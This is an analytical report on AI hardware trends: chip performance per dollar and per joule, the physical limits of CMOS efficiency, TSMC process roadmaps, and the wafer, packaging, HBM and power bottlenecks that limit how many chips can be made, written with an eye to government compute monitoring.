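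This makes short trend lines very unreliable. An analyst who extended the 6% trend from mid-2024 would have expected the average dollar to buy about 9% more performance by the end of 2025, but it bought 2.4 times as much as in mid-2024. An analyst who fitted a line to the last six quarters of the data would have overestimated progress, concluding that performance per dollar doubles every year. It rose by only about 2% between the last two of those quarters, because most buyers had already switched. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin in its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026, so the first half of 2026 may well have been another period of little improvement.

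Even the twelve-quarter fit covers less than two full generations. Comparing only its first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year instead of 49%, still counting the GB300 at its full TPP. The supercomputer trend has a similar weakness. The leading system at the start of 2019 used V100s, and the leading system of March 2025 used H100s and H200s, which have about eight times the V100's peak 16-bit performance. Over six years, that increase also works out to about 40% a year, well below the fitted 60%.

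A government could reduce this problem by fitting trends over several complete generations, and by separately recording when each generation goes on sale and its share of spending. The spending shares would have given some warning of the jump. Blackwell already accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, when the average had risen only about 25% from the previous quarter.

### Total supply

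The amount of compute sold each quarter has grown much faster than the efficiency of chips, because buyers have also spent far more. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. Compute sold is the product of the two, so it grew by a factor of about 40.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Later that year, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave a rate of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI fitted both rates to the compute sold each quarter, although the first can be mistaken for growth in the installed stock. The rates differ mainly because the lower one starts in 2024, while the higher one includes the boom of 2023. Nvidia and Google together added about 91,000 H100-equivalents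 in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 in the same quarter a year later, a roughly sixfold increase.

The stock and the additions grow at different rates after such a boom. Suppose companies add 1 unit of compute in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Additions grow 2.5-fold in each of the last two years, but the total stock grows 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold. The stock keeps growing faster for a while because it started so small. Governments can use the stock to measure how much compute exists and the additions to spot a slowdown early. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in additions has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

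An older Epoch AI estimate, limited to Nvidia, puts growth in the accumulated stock at 2.3 times a year since 2019. At that pace, about four years after a new generation is introduced, it and all earlier generations make up less than half of the total. So a new feature, including one that a regulator requires, could take several years to reach most installed chips.

Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold largely from company revenue and estimated prices. It does not subtract chips that have failed or have not yet been installed in a data centre, so none of these estimates shows how many chips are running.

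Li estimated that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. Much of this gain probably comes from the spread of the GB300. If so, the gap between the two growth rates should narrow once such systems make up most of the stock, unless the next generation brings a similar jump.

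### When prices rise while chips improve

Renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though newer chips give more performance per dollar. CNAS, an American think tank, reported this in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), using data from SemiAnalysis and from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks rental prices. Better chips should make older ones cheaper to rent, and rents for a given amount of compute did fall for years. If a GB300 gives 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100, then on purchase cost alone an H100 would have to sell for less than half its price to compete, and its rent should fall too. *Silicon ceiling*, a 2026 news article, reported that the rent had instead risen by around 30% since November, because customers who couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones.

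CNAS attributes the increase to demand growing faster than manufacturers could supply chips. Epoch AI estimated that demand for generated tokens, at current prices, was growing roughly tenfold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. But even half that rate would have exceeded the 4.6-fold rise in inference capacity.

The AI chips on sale in 2026 were the best so far, but rents had risen, so many developers could afford less compute than before. After a 30% increase in rent, a fixed budget pays for 23% fewer H100-hours, and a training run that cost $100 million costs $130 million. A government that measured efficiency by rents would have concluded that AI hardware was getting worse, while one that tracked only specifications would have missed the drop in how much compute developers could afford.

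A monitor should record physical efficiency and performance per dollar as separate series for different purposes. Performance per watt and per square millimetre of silicon are better evidence of technical progress because they do not depend on the market. Purchase prices reflect the seller's profit as well as the technology. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's performance per dollar rose by 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, although the chip did not change. Its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounts for the rest of the increase.

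Rents are best for measuring scarcity, as long as the monitor follows one chip model over time. An H100 has the same peak performance today as in 2022, so a change in its rent can't reflect better hardware, although better software can make each hour more valuable. The monitor would also need to compare rents from the same cloud company for the same contract length, because the gap between Oracle's and Vultr's prices for the B200 was far larger than a 30% increase.

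## Where the improvements come from and how far they can go

Most of the improvement in AI chips since 2012 came from changes in design, and designers can't repeat several of the largest ones. The best-known breakdown is by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, compared the K20X, an Nvidia chip from 2012, with the H100. Peak performance for inference had risen from about 4 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second, and Dally split this thousandfold gain into four factors. A year later, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Dally extended the comparison to the B200:

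| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16× | 32× |
| Richer instructions (matrix circuits) | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Peak performance rose fivefold from the H100 to the B200. Halving the number of bits used to represent each number again doubled performance, and adding a second die doubled it once more, so all other changes contributed a factor of only about 1.25. Over the twelve years from the K20X to the B200, energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, a quarter of the rise in performance, because the B200 draws about four times as much power.

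This account comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. The company's write-up of the talk, *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), credits Dally's research team with helping to deliver the gain. The comparison starts with 32-bit numbers, ends with 8-bit ones, and assumes that half of the H100's inputs are zeros. Still, the total is consistent with independent data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of each year's fastest Nvidia chip grew by 69% a year, or about 190-fold in ten years. Doubling that for 8-bit numbers, and again for skipped zeros, gives about 750-fold. A developer who needed 16-bit numbers and had no zeros to skip got roughly a fifth of Dally's thousandfold gain.

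The split between the factors is less certain. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported on the same talk but attributed 4× to number formats and 100× to architecture. The two versions differ because the size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. Going from 32 to 8 bits makes the multiplier about 16 times smaller, but reduces the number of bits moved around the chip only by a factor of four. Dally's own method also seems to have changed, since he counts the two halvings from 32 to 8 bits as a factor of 16 but the third, to 4 bits, as a factor of only two.

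The 2.5× for manufacturing probably understates its contribution, because smaller transistors also gave designers room on the die for matrix circuits. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, lists rising transistor counts and better manufacturing as causes alongside specialised design.

### Fewer bits, matrix circuits and skipped zeros

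Shorter numbers save energy in the multiplier and let the chip fetch more numbers with the same memory bandwidth, but they are less accurate. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If those values are evenly spaced whole numbers, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally showed that spacing the values by a constant ratio instead cuts the worst error to 9%.

Even so, The Next Platform quotes Dally as warning that simply going from 8 to 4 bits makes a network's accuracy "drop precipitously". One remedy is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 values that 4 bits allow cover the range that group uses. Nvidia's researchers built a small test chip this way and measured 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times the H100's 8-bit figure. They ran it at a very low voltage with half the inputs set to zero, so a full-size product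 would be less efficient.

Scale factors also take up bits. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, each 4-bit number occupies 4.5 bits in effect, and a 2-bit number would occupy 2.5. The 4-bit format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. If each halving doubled the speed, the remaining gain would be fourfold at most.

Matrix circuits save energy differently, by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the inputs. In Dally's figures, which come from an old 45-nanometre process, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 16-bit multiplication and addition together take only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy goes into overhead. Nvidia's tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. The first version, in 2017, did 64 multiplications and additions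 per clock cycle. The arithmetic for one such instruction takes 110 to 160 picojoules, so the same 30 picojoules of overhead make up only 16–21% of the total. Removing all the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.3 at most.

Chips also use more transistors than their arithmetic requires. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000 per operation, around ten times the minimum. A more specialised chip could remove some of this overhead, but it would run fewer kinds of program.

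Nvidia has already made one trade of this sort by cutting back on circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI doesn't need. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia can give the space it saved to AI circuits only once. As matrix circuits get faster, other steps account for more of the delay. Softmax, the step that turns a network's attention scores into proportions, requires exponentials, which matrix circuits don't compute. According to Nvidia, Rubin has up to four times Blackwell's throughput for exponentials, to keep softmax from slowing the chip down.

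Chips can skip zeros because multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip them when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This fixed pattern keeps the circuit simple and doubles the peak speed, but developers have to force a network's weights into it, which can reduce accuracy.

Rubin creates the pattern during inference by dropping intermediate results that are close to zero. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that most models need no changes. Nvidia supported this with its own benchmark results and one pair of images, which ServeTheHome called handpicked. Rubin's peak speed when skipping zeros is only 1.43 times its ordinary 4-bit peak. Keeping one number in four instead of two could in theory double the speed, if networks remain accurate enough.

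In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold gain from better number formats, zero-skipping and data movement together, and gave no date.

### Memory, larger packages and faster links

Moving data now takes far more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip and 5 for reading one bit from memory outside the chip. Reading a 16-bit number from that memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, or about 500 times the energy of one operation. To save energy, designers keep data close to the arithmetic units and reuse it as often as possible.

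The largest single improvement in memory came from a change of technology. When Nvidia adopted HBM in 2016, its best memory bandwidth more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's HBM chips has since grown by 27% a year. The newest version, HBM4, has twice as many data connections per stack as its predecessor, and according to Nvidia's specification page, Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B300.

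Chips have also grown by combining dies, because a single die can't get much larger. A lithography machine can expose at most about 858 square millimetres of a wafer at a time, which engineers call the reticle limit, and the H100's die already takes up 814. Blackwell and Rubin each join two dies of about this size so that software can treat them as one chip. In Blackwell, the connection between the dies carries 10 terabytes per second.

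A second die doubles the performance of a chip without improving performance per square millimetre or per watt. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) argues that Rubin is not strictly more efficient per joule than Blackwell, because the power rating rose from about 1 kilowatt for the B200 to between 1.8 and 2.3. Comparing Rubin with the B300, which draws 1.1 kilowatts, shows that this depends on the number format:

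| Peak operations per joule, in trillions | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.0 | 1.7–2.2 |
| 8-bit | 4.1 | 7.6–9.7 |
| 4-bit | 12.7 | 15–19 |

Efficiency about doubled with 8-bit numbers but improved little or not at all with 16-bit numbers. An official who looked only at performance per chip would see a 16-bit improvement of 1.8 times and could easily mistake higher power use for technical progress.

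Packages will keep growing. TSMC (2026) makes packages with 5.5 times the area of the lithography field and plans a version with 14 times that area for 2028, which would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. That is two stacks per compute die, compared with four in Rubin. To maintain the bandwidth per die, each stack would need to provide 4.8 terabytes per second, twice as much as Rubin's. SK Hynix has previewed a stack with 4 terabytes per second (Wccftech, *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*, 2026). Customers can choose a different mix of dies and stacks, but a package full of compute dies would make the memory bottleneck worse.

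Nvidia also plans to stack dies on top of each other, starting with its 2028 generation, Feynman, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Stacking shortens the wires between dies, and shorter wires take less energy to charge. Stacking also concentrates heat, because heat from one die may have to pass through another to reach the cooling system. Like side-by-side dies, stacks increase performance per chip mainly by using more silicon.

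The links between packages have roughly kept pace with the chips. They carry 0.9 terabytes per second for each H100, 1.8 for each B200 and 3 for each Rubin. Rubin's links also need less coordination, because Rubin counts incoming writes to tell when data has arrived, while the receiver on older chips repeatedly checks a flag in memory.

Inside a rack, these links run over copper, which loses signal over distance, so larger groups of chips need optical links. TSMC places the optical components inside the chip package, which it says doubles the link's power efficiency and cuts its delay by 90% compared with a plug-in module on the circuit board. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that Nvidia will use such optics to connect 576 chips in its Rubin Ultra generation and 1,152 in Feynman. As with the GB300 racks, these larger groups could raise inference capacity considerably without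 changing a chip's peak FLOP/s.

### Transistors and the manufacturing roadmaps

A transistor is a switch that lets current flow through a channel when a voltage is applied to its gate. Each time it switches, it charges or drains a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage therefore used to be the most effective way to save energy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) notes that voltages have effectively stopped falling, and that new process nodes now save energy by reducing the capacitance. Chips run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Reaching 0.5 volts would cut switching energy by about half.

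New transistor shapes give the gate more control over the channel. In older, flat transistors, the gate lay on top of the channel, and some current leaked through even when the transistor was off. In the 2010s, manufacturers introduced FinFETs, in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion flat transistors, the number in an H100, would leak about 520 watts, compared with about 0.01 watts for FinFETs. TSMC has moved to nanosheets, thin layers of silicon surrounded by the gate, at its 2-nanometre node. Since FinFETs had already removed most of the leakage, nanosheets mainly allow transistors to keep shrinking and still switch off properly.

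Power delivery from the back of the chip addresses a shortage of space for wires. On current chips, the wires for signals and for power all sit above the transistors and compete for room. Moving the power lines underneath leaves more space for signals and gives the current a more direct path. TSMC's first node with this feature, A16, is otherwise very similar to its N2P node, so a comparison of the two nearly isolates the gain. The planned nodes, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), are:

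| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Or power at the same speed | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 (backside power) | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× | 2027 |
| A14 (second-generation nanosheets) | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.2× | 2028 |
| A13 (shrink of A14) | A14 | not published | not published | 1.06× (logic only) | 2029 |
| A12 (A14 technology with backside power) | A16 | not published | not published | not published | 2029 |

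TSMC intends A16 and A12 for AI and other data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. That would cut power by 25–30%, giving 33–43% more work per joule, or 15–20% a year from 2027 to 2029. The 2.5× gain that Dally attributes to manufacturing works out to about 10% a year over a decade. Both rates are far below the 40% annual improvement in leading chips' energy efficiency reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). To stay on that trend, designers would have to get the rest from improvements in number formats, circuits and data movement.

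Announced dates can also be a poor guide to when AI chips will improve. TSMC had planned its A16 process for 2026 and now lists it for 2027. It says the process will be ready on time but that volume production depends on customers. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (2026) reports that Nvidia will use A16 for Feynman in 2028. If so, Nvidia's customers will benefit from A16's backside power delivery about two years after TSMC's original date.

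None of these TSMC nodes requires High-NA EUV, a newer and very expensive kind of lithography machine that prints finer patterns. Intel plans to use it for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028. TSMC's decision to do without it suggests that progress over the next few years doesn't depend on it, although a clear lead for Intel's 14A would be evidence that it does.

SRAM, the memory built into the chip, has shrunk much less than logic. Its cells barely got smaller between TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre nodes, so adding more SRAM leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. TSMC's figures for A14 suggest that this constraint will ease somewhat. The 1.2× density gain is for a typical chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. Since logic alone improves by 1.23×, the SRAM and analog circuits together must improve by about 1.17× on average. But both published figures are rounded, and if the true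 overall gain were 1.15×, the SRAM and analog circuits would improve by only 1.08×.

Longer-range projections are more pessimistic. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 nanometres at the 3-nanometre node to 38 in 2037. Even if transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, density would rise only 1.6-fold. Stacking and better layouts could increase density further.

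### The energy ceiling

Physics also limits how efficient conventional chips can become. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this ceiling for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors. They add up the two main uses of energy in an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

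For each quantity they estimate a range for the best chip that anyone could build with 4-bit numbers:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 20 picofarads | 200 picofarads |
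| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The estimate of energy per switch starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A switch that used only this much energy would constantly flip by accident, so a reliable one needs ten to a few hundred times as much. The lower figure of 30 transistors is based on a 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, with perhaps a tenth of them switching at any one time. The upper figure allows for control circuits.

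On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the ranges are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and about the same for the wires. Together, these energies allow roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and found a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in many draws one of the two energies is high and makes up most of the total.

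To compare this with the H100, they divide by 16, on the assumption that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². In their estimate there is an even chance that improvement stops before reaching this level. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, the time to get there is:

**years = ln(207) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 16**

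Counting from the H100's release in 2022, that would be 2038. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 41 to 1,040 times the H100 for the ceiling and 2033 to 2043 for the date. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses this estimate, sets its low case two standard deviations down, at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 4 bits. Rubin's 4-bit peak is already within a factor of about ten of that low case.

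Recent progress at 16 bits has been much slower than 40% a year. From the H100 to Rubin, peak efficiency rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 in four years, whereas the 40% trend would have given a factor of 3.8. With 8-bit numbers, it rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4, or 28–36% a year. The 16-year figure is therefore best read as a projection of the old trend, and reaching the ceiling could well take longer.

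*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor on energy much higher, at about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), and concludes that progress is already flattening. It cites Ho and colleagues, among others, but their central estimate is 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. Rubin's peak 4-bit performance works out to 52–66 femtojoules per operation, so a floor of 100 can't apply to all number formats.

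A more serious weakness is that the ceiling covers arithmetic but mostly leaves out memory. Ho and colleagues assume wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit, because they want an upper limit on efficiency. A chip at the ceiling would use 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, but reading one 16-bit number from external memory would still take 80 picojoules at today's rate, about as much energy as 23,000 operations. Unless memory improves enormously, most AI work would stop benefiting from better arithmetic long before arithmetic reached the ceiling.

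The ceiling on efficiency will also eventually limit how cheap compute can get, though not soon. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices, while the chip itself costs $30,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost of chip and electricity would fall only elevenfold. After that, cheaper compute would require cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

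The 207-fold estimate assumes chips that work roughly as today's do. Their digital circuits store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, contain no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and operate irreversibly, meaning that whenever a transistor or wire discharges, nearly all of its stored energy turns into heat. Reversible computing would break this last assumption. Its circuits avoid erasing information, so Landauer's minimum no longer applies, and they charge and discharge gradually so that the chip can recover most of the energy and reuse it. Designers would have to rework the circuits substantially to keep their timing aligned. The estimate would not apply to a practical reversible processor, whereas better nanosheets, backside power and finer lithography would only bring chips closer to the estimated ceiling.

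## What limits the number of chips that can be made

AI compute grows when chips get better and when manufacturers make more of them, but specification sheets show only the first. Epoch AI reported a doubling of Broadcom's TPU compute for the third quarter of 2026. This came mostly from volume, as there were 65% more chips and the average chip was only about 21% faster (2 ÷ 1.65).

A manufacturing advance can add compute even if no product changes at all. If a factory gets twice as many working dies from each wafer, it can supply twice as many chips with exactly the same speed, bandwidth and power rating, as long as there is enough memory and packaging for them. The scarcest input sets the output:

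**chips made = packaging yield × the smallest of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (packages the lines can start) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)**

A designer with enough dies for 100,000 chips, packaging for 80,000 and HBM for 60,000 can make at most 60,000 chips, and more dies would not raise that number.

### Leading-edge wafers and yield

A new factory for logic wafers takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, mainly because of its clean rooms, according to CNAS. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, gives start dates for three of the company's new 3-nanometre factories. The building for the second Arizona factory is finished, and TSMC is installing machines there for production from the third quarter of 2027. One new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028.

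TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which avoids the wait for a new building but leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre chips. Total capacity grows slowly, historically by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to a Korean report on the same call, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

How many chips these wafers become depends on yield. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

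**Y = exp(−A·D)**

The yield, or share of dies that work, is Y = exp(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the H100's. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%, and about 29 dies work. At 0.3, it is exp(−2.4), or 9%, and only about 6 work. Two factories that process the same number of wafers for the same chip could therefore differ about fivefold in output because of their defect densities, which manufacturers rarely publish.

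Real yields of large dies are usually better than this model predicts, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits to let them switch off a faulty part and still sell the die. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its data on chip components, gives typical yields of 50–85% for advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end. These are estimates, since neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose the figures. A wafer produces 1.7 times as many working dies at 85% yield as at 50%.

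Designers can reduce the effect of defects by building a chip from several smaller dies. The table compares one die of 800 square millimetres with four of 200, assuming that a wafer holds 256 of the small ones:

| Defects per cm² | Chips per wafer, one large die each | Chips per wafer, four small dies each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 35 |

Tripling the defects now cuts output by a third instead of four-fifths, because each defect ruins a quarter as much silicon. This works only if the manufacturer tests the small dies first and joins only the good ones. If it joined four untested dies, the chance that all of them worked would again be exp(−0.8) at the lowest defect rate. The connections between dies also take up area and use energy. Blackwell and Rubin don't get this benefit, because each of their two dies is about as large as a lithography machine can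 print.

### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging has expanded faster than any other input to a chip. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI rise from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. By these estimates, capacity more than doubled in 2024 and roughly doubled again in 2025. The analysts expect it to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

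Packaging has its own yield, and when a package fails, the maker usually loses the logic dies and memory attached to it. Epoch AI puts the yield of the established version of CoWoS at 95–99%. The newer version that Nvidia needed for Blackwell started with a lower yield, but a change to a photomask had fixed the main problem by late 2024. This is another case where output could rise without a new factory or specification.

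Memory production takes longer to expand. The Canadian think tank CIGI reports in *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* that a new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip. CSIS judges in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that SK Hynix's planned plants are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027. Memory makers can move existing lines from ordinary memory (DRAM) to HBM, but CNAS reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM. When they do, phone and computer makers get less memory and pay more for it.

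Chip output can also grow more slowly than HBM output, because the amount of HBM in each chip can increase. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288, so a manufacturer that switched from the H200 to the B300 would need about twice as much HBM to make the same number of chips.

Chipmakers have reasons to expand cautiously. According to CNAS, repeated gluts reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones today. During the pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers that treated those orders as real demand ended up with excess capacity.

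### Power and data-centre space

Electricity limits how many chips can run, and it affects production indirectly through orders. CNAS points out that a company that expects to be short of power will buy fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. A large data centre usually takes at least a year to build, and a new grid connection can take several years.

According to CNAS, power was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and chips became the most common limit in 2026. The change didn't reach every company at once. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. TSMC has a strong interest in knowing whether its customers can use the chips they order, so it sent teams to check power supply and construction at American data centres. In October 2026,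 it described the results as good.

### How the bottleneck moved

In 2025, packaging and HBM limited the production of AI chips much more than logic dies did. Epoch AI reached this conclusion in 2026 by estimating how much of the world's supply went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The four companies took more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A later version of the estimate puts these shares at 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic dies.

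The later version works in three steps:

1. Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component per quarter. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers by an estimated price per wafer and adds about a tenth for other manufacturers. For CoWoS, it interpolates between the analysts' year-end figures. For HBM, it divides a memory maker's HBM revenue by that maker's estimated market share.
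2. It estimates how many chips the four designers made, starting from sales and shifting them back by eight to ten weeks to when the components were used. It adds unsold stock, including 600,000–700,000 H20s that export controls left in Nvidia's inventory.
3. It converts the chips into wafers, packages and memory with estimates of die size, yield and memory per chip, then divides by supply.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, but the contrast between logic and the other two, HBM and CoWoS, would remain even with big errors in them. If logic yields were half what Epoch AI assumed, the designers' share of logic wafers would double to about 20%. They could still have bought more by outbidding phone makers. They had much less room to do that with HBM or CoWoS, which have few other customers.

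AI chips' high share of HBM doesn't prove a shortage. They would use most of the HBM even in a glut, and Epoch AI's measure of HBM supply counts only what the makers sold, so it doesn't include idle capacity. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three makers had effectively sold out. Epoch AI also cites reports that customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its EUV machines.

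The quarterly figures show the bottleneck moving from CoWoS to HBM. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83% in the second, as TSMC's new lines started up. Their share of HBM rose from 64% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025, and reached 97% by the end of that year. The first increase is a poor measure of their demand, because new American export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM just before, and the four designers' own purchases rose by only about 15%. From the first quarter of 2025 to the fourth, however, the four designers' purchases roughly doubled.

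By late 2026, the inputs in shortest supply were probably memory and 3-nanometre wafers. Logic had been easy to get partly because AI chips used 5-nanometre processes, while much of the demand for 3 nanometres came from phones. Then Nvidia moved to 3 nanometres with Rubin, and Google did so with its TPU v7. CNAS reports that utilisation of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of that year, and that TSMC was delaying maintenance to increase output. A combined share for 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, like Epoch AI's, would hide a shortage at one node.

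TSMC's outlook worsened during the year. In April its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected supply to meet demand in 2027. 박 reports that in October the company said supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei sounded less sure on the same day, saying that the gap between supply and demand was still large but that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

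The memory shortage may last longer. SK Hynix's chief executive said in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, the company still expected shortages through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The shortage of CoWoS packaging had eased, but not for everyone. Limited CoWoS capacity was reportedly why analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

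Companies that sell scarce goods benefit when buyers believe in the scarcity, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Investors were less convinced, and SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, partly because of fears that bottlenecks in data-centre construction would slow AI spending. If those fears prove right, power and buildings could again become the limit while the new chip factories are still being built.

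### Early public signs of output

Capital spending gives the longest warning of changes in supply, often two years or more. According to CNAS, TSMC and the major memory makers spent less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, and the shortage of 2026 followed. An analyst who noticed this in 2024 could have predicted that supply would be slow to respond, though not that demand would grow so fast. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, and SK Hynix at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion), up from about 30 trillion in 2025. Much of the resulting capacity will probably arrive in 2028 or later.

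These budgets cover all kinds of chips, and a company can only spend them if it can get the machines. According to an outline of a talk on memory published by SEMI, a chip industry association, equipment deliveries, line conversions and new factories all take multiple years. TSMC also described equipment supply as tight in October 2026. Machine makers' orders and deliveries are therefore a useful check on announced budgets. Once a company is installing machines in a finished building, production may be less than a year away, as in Arizona.

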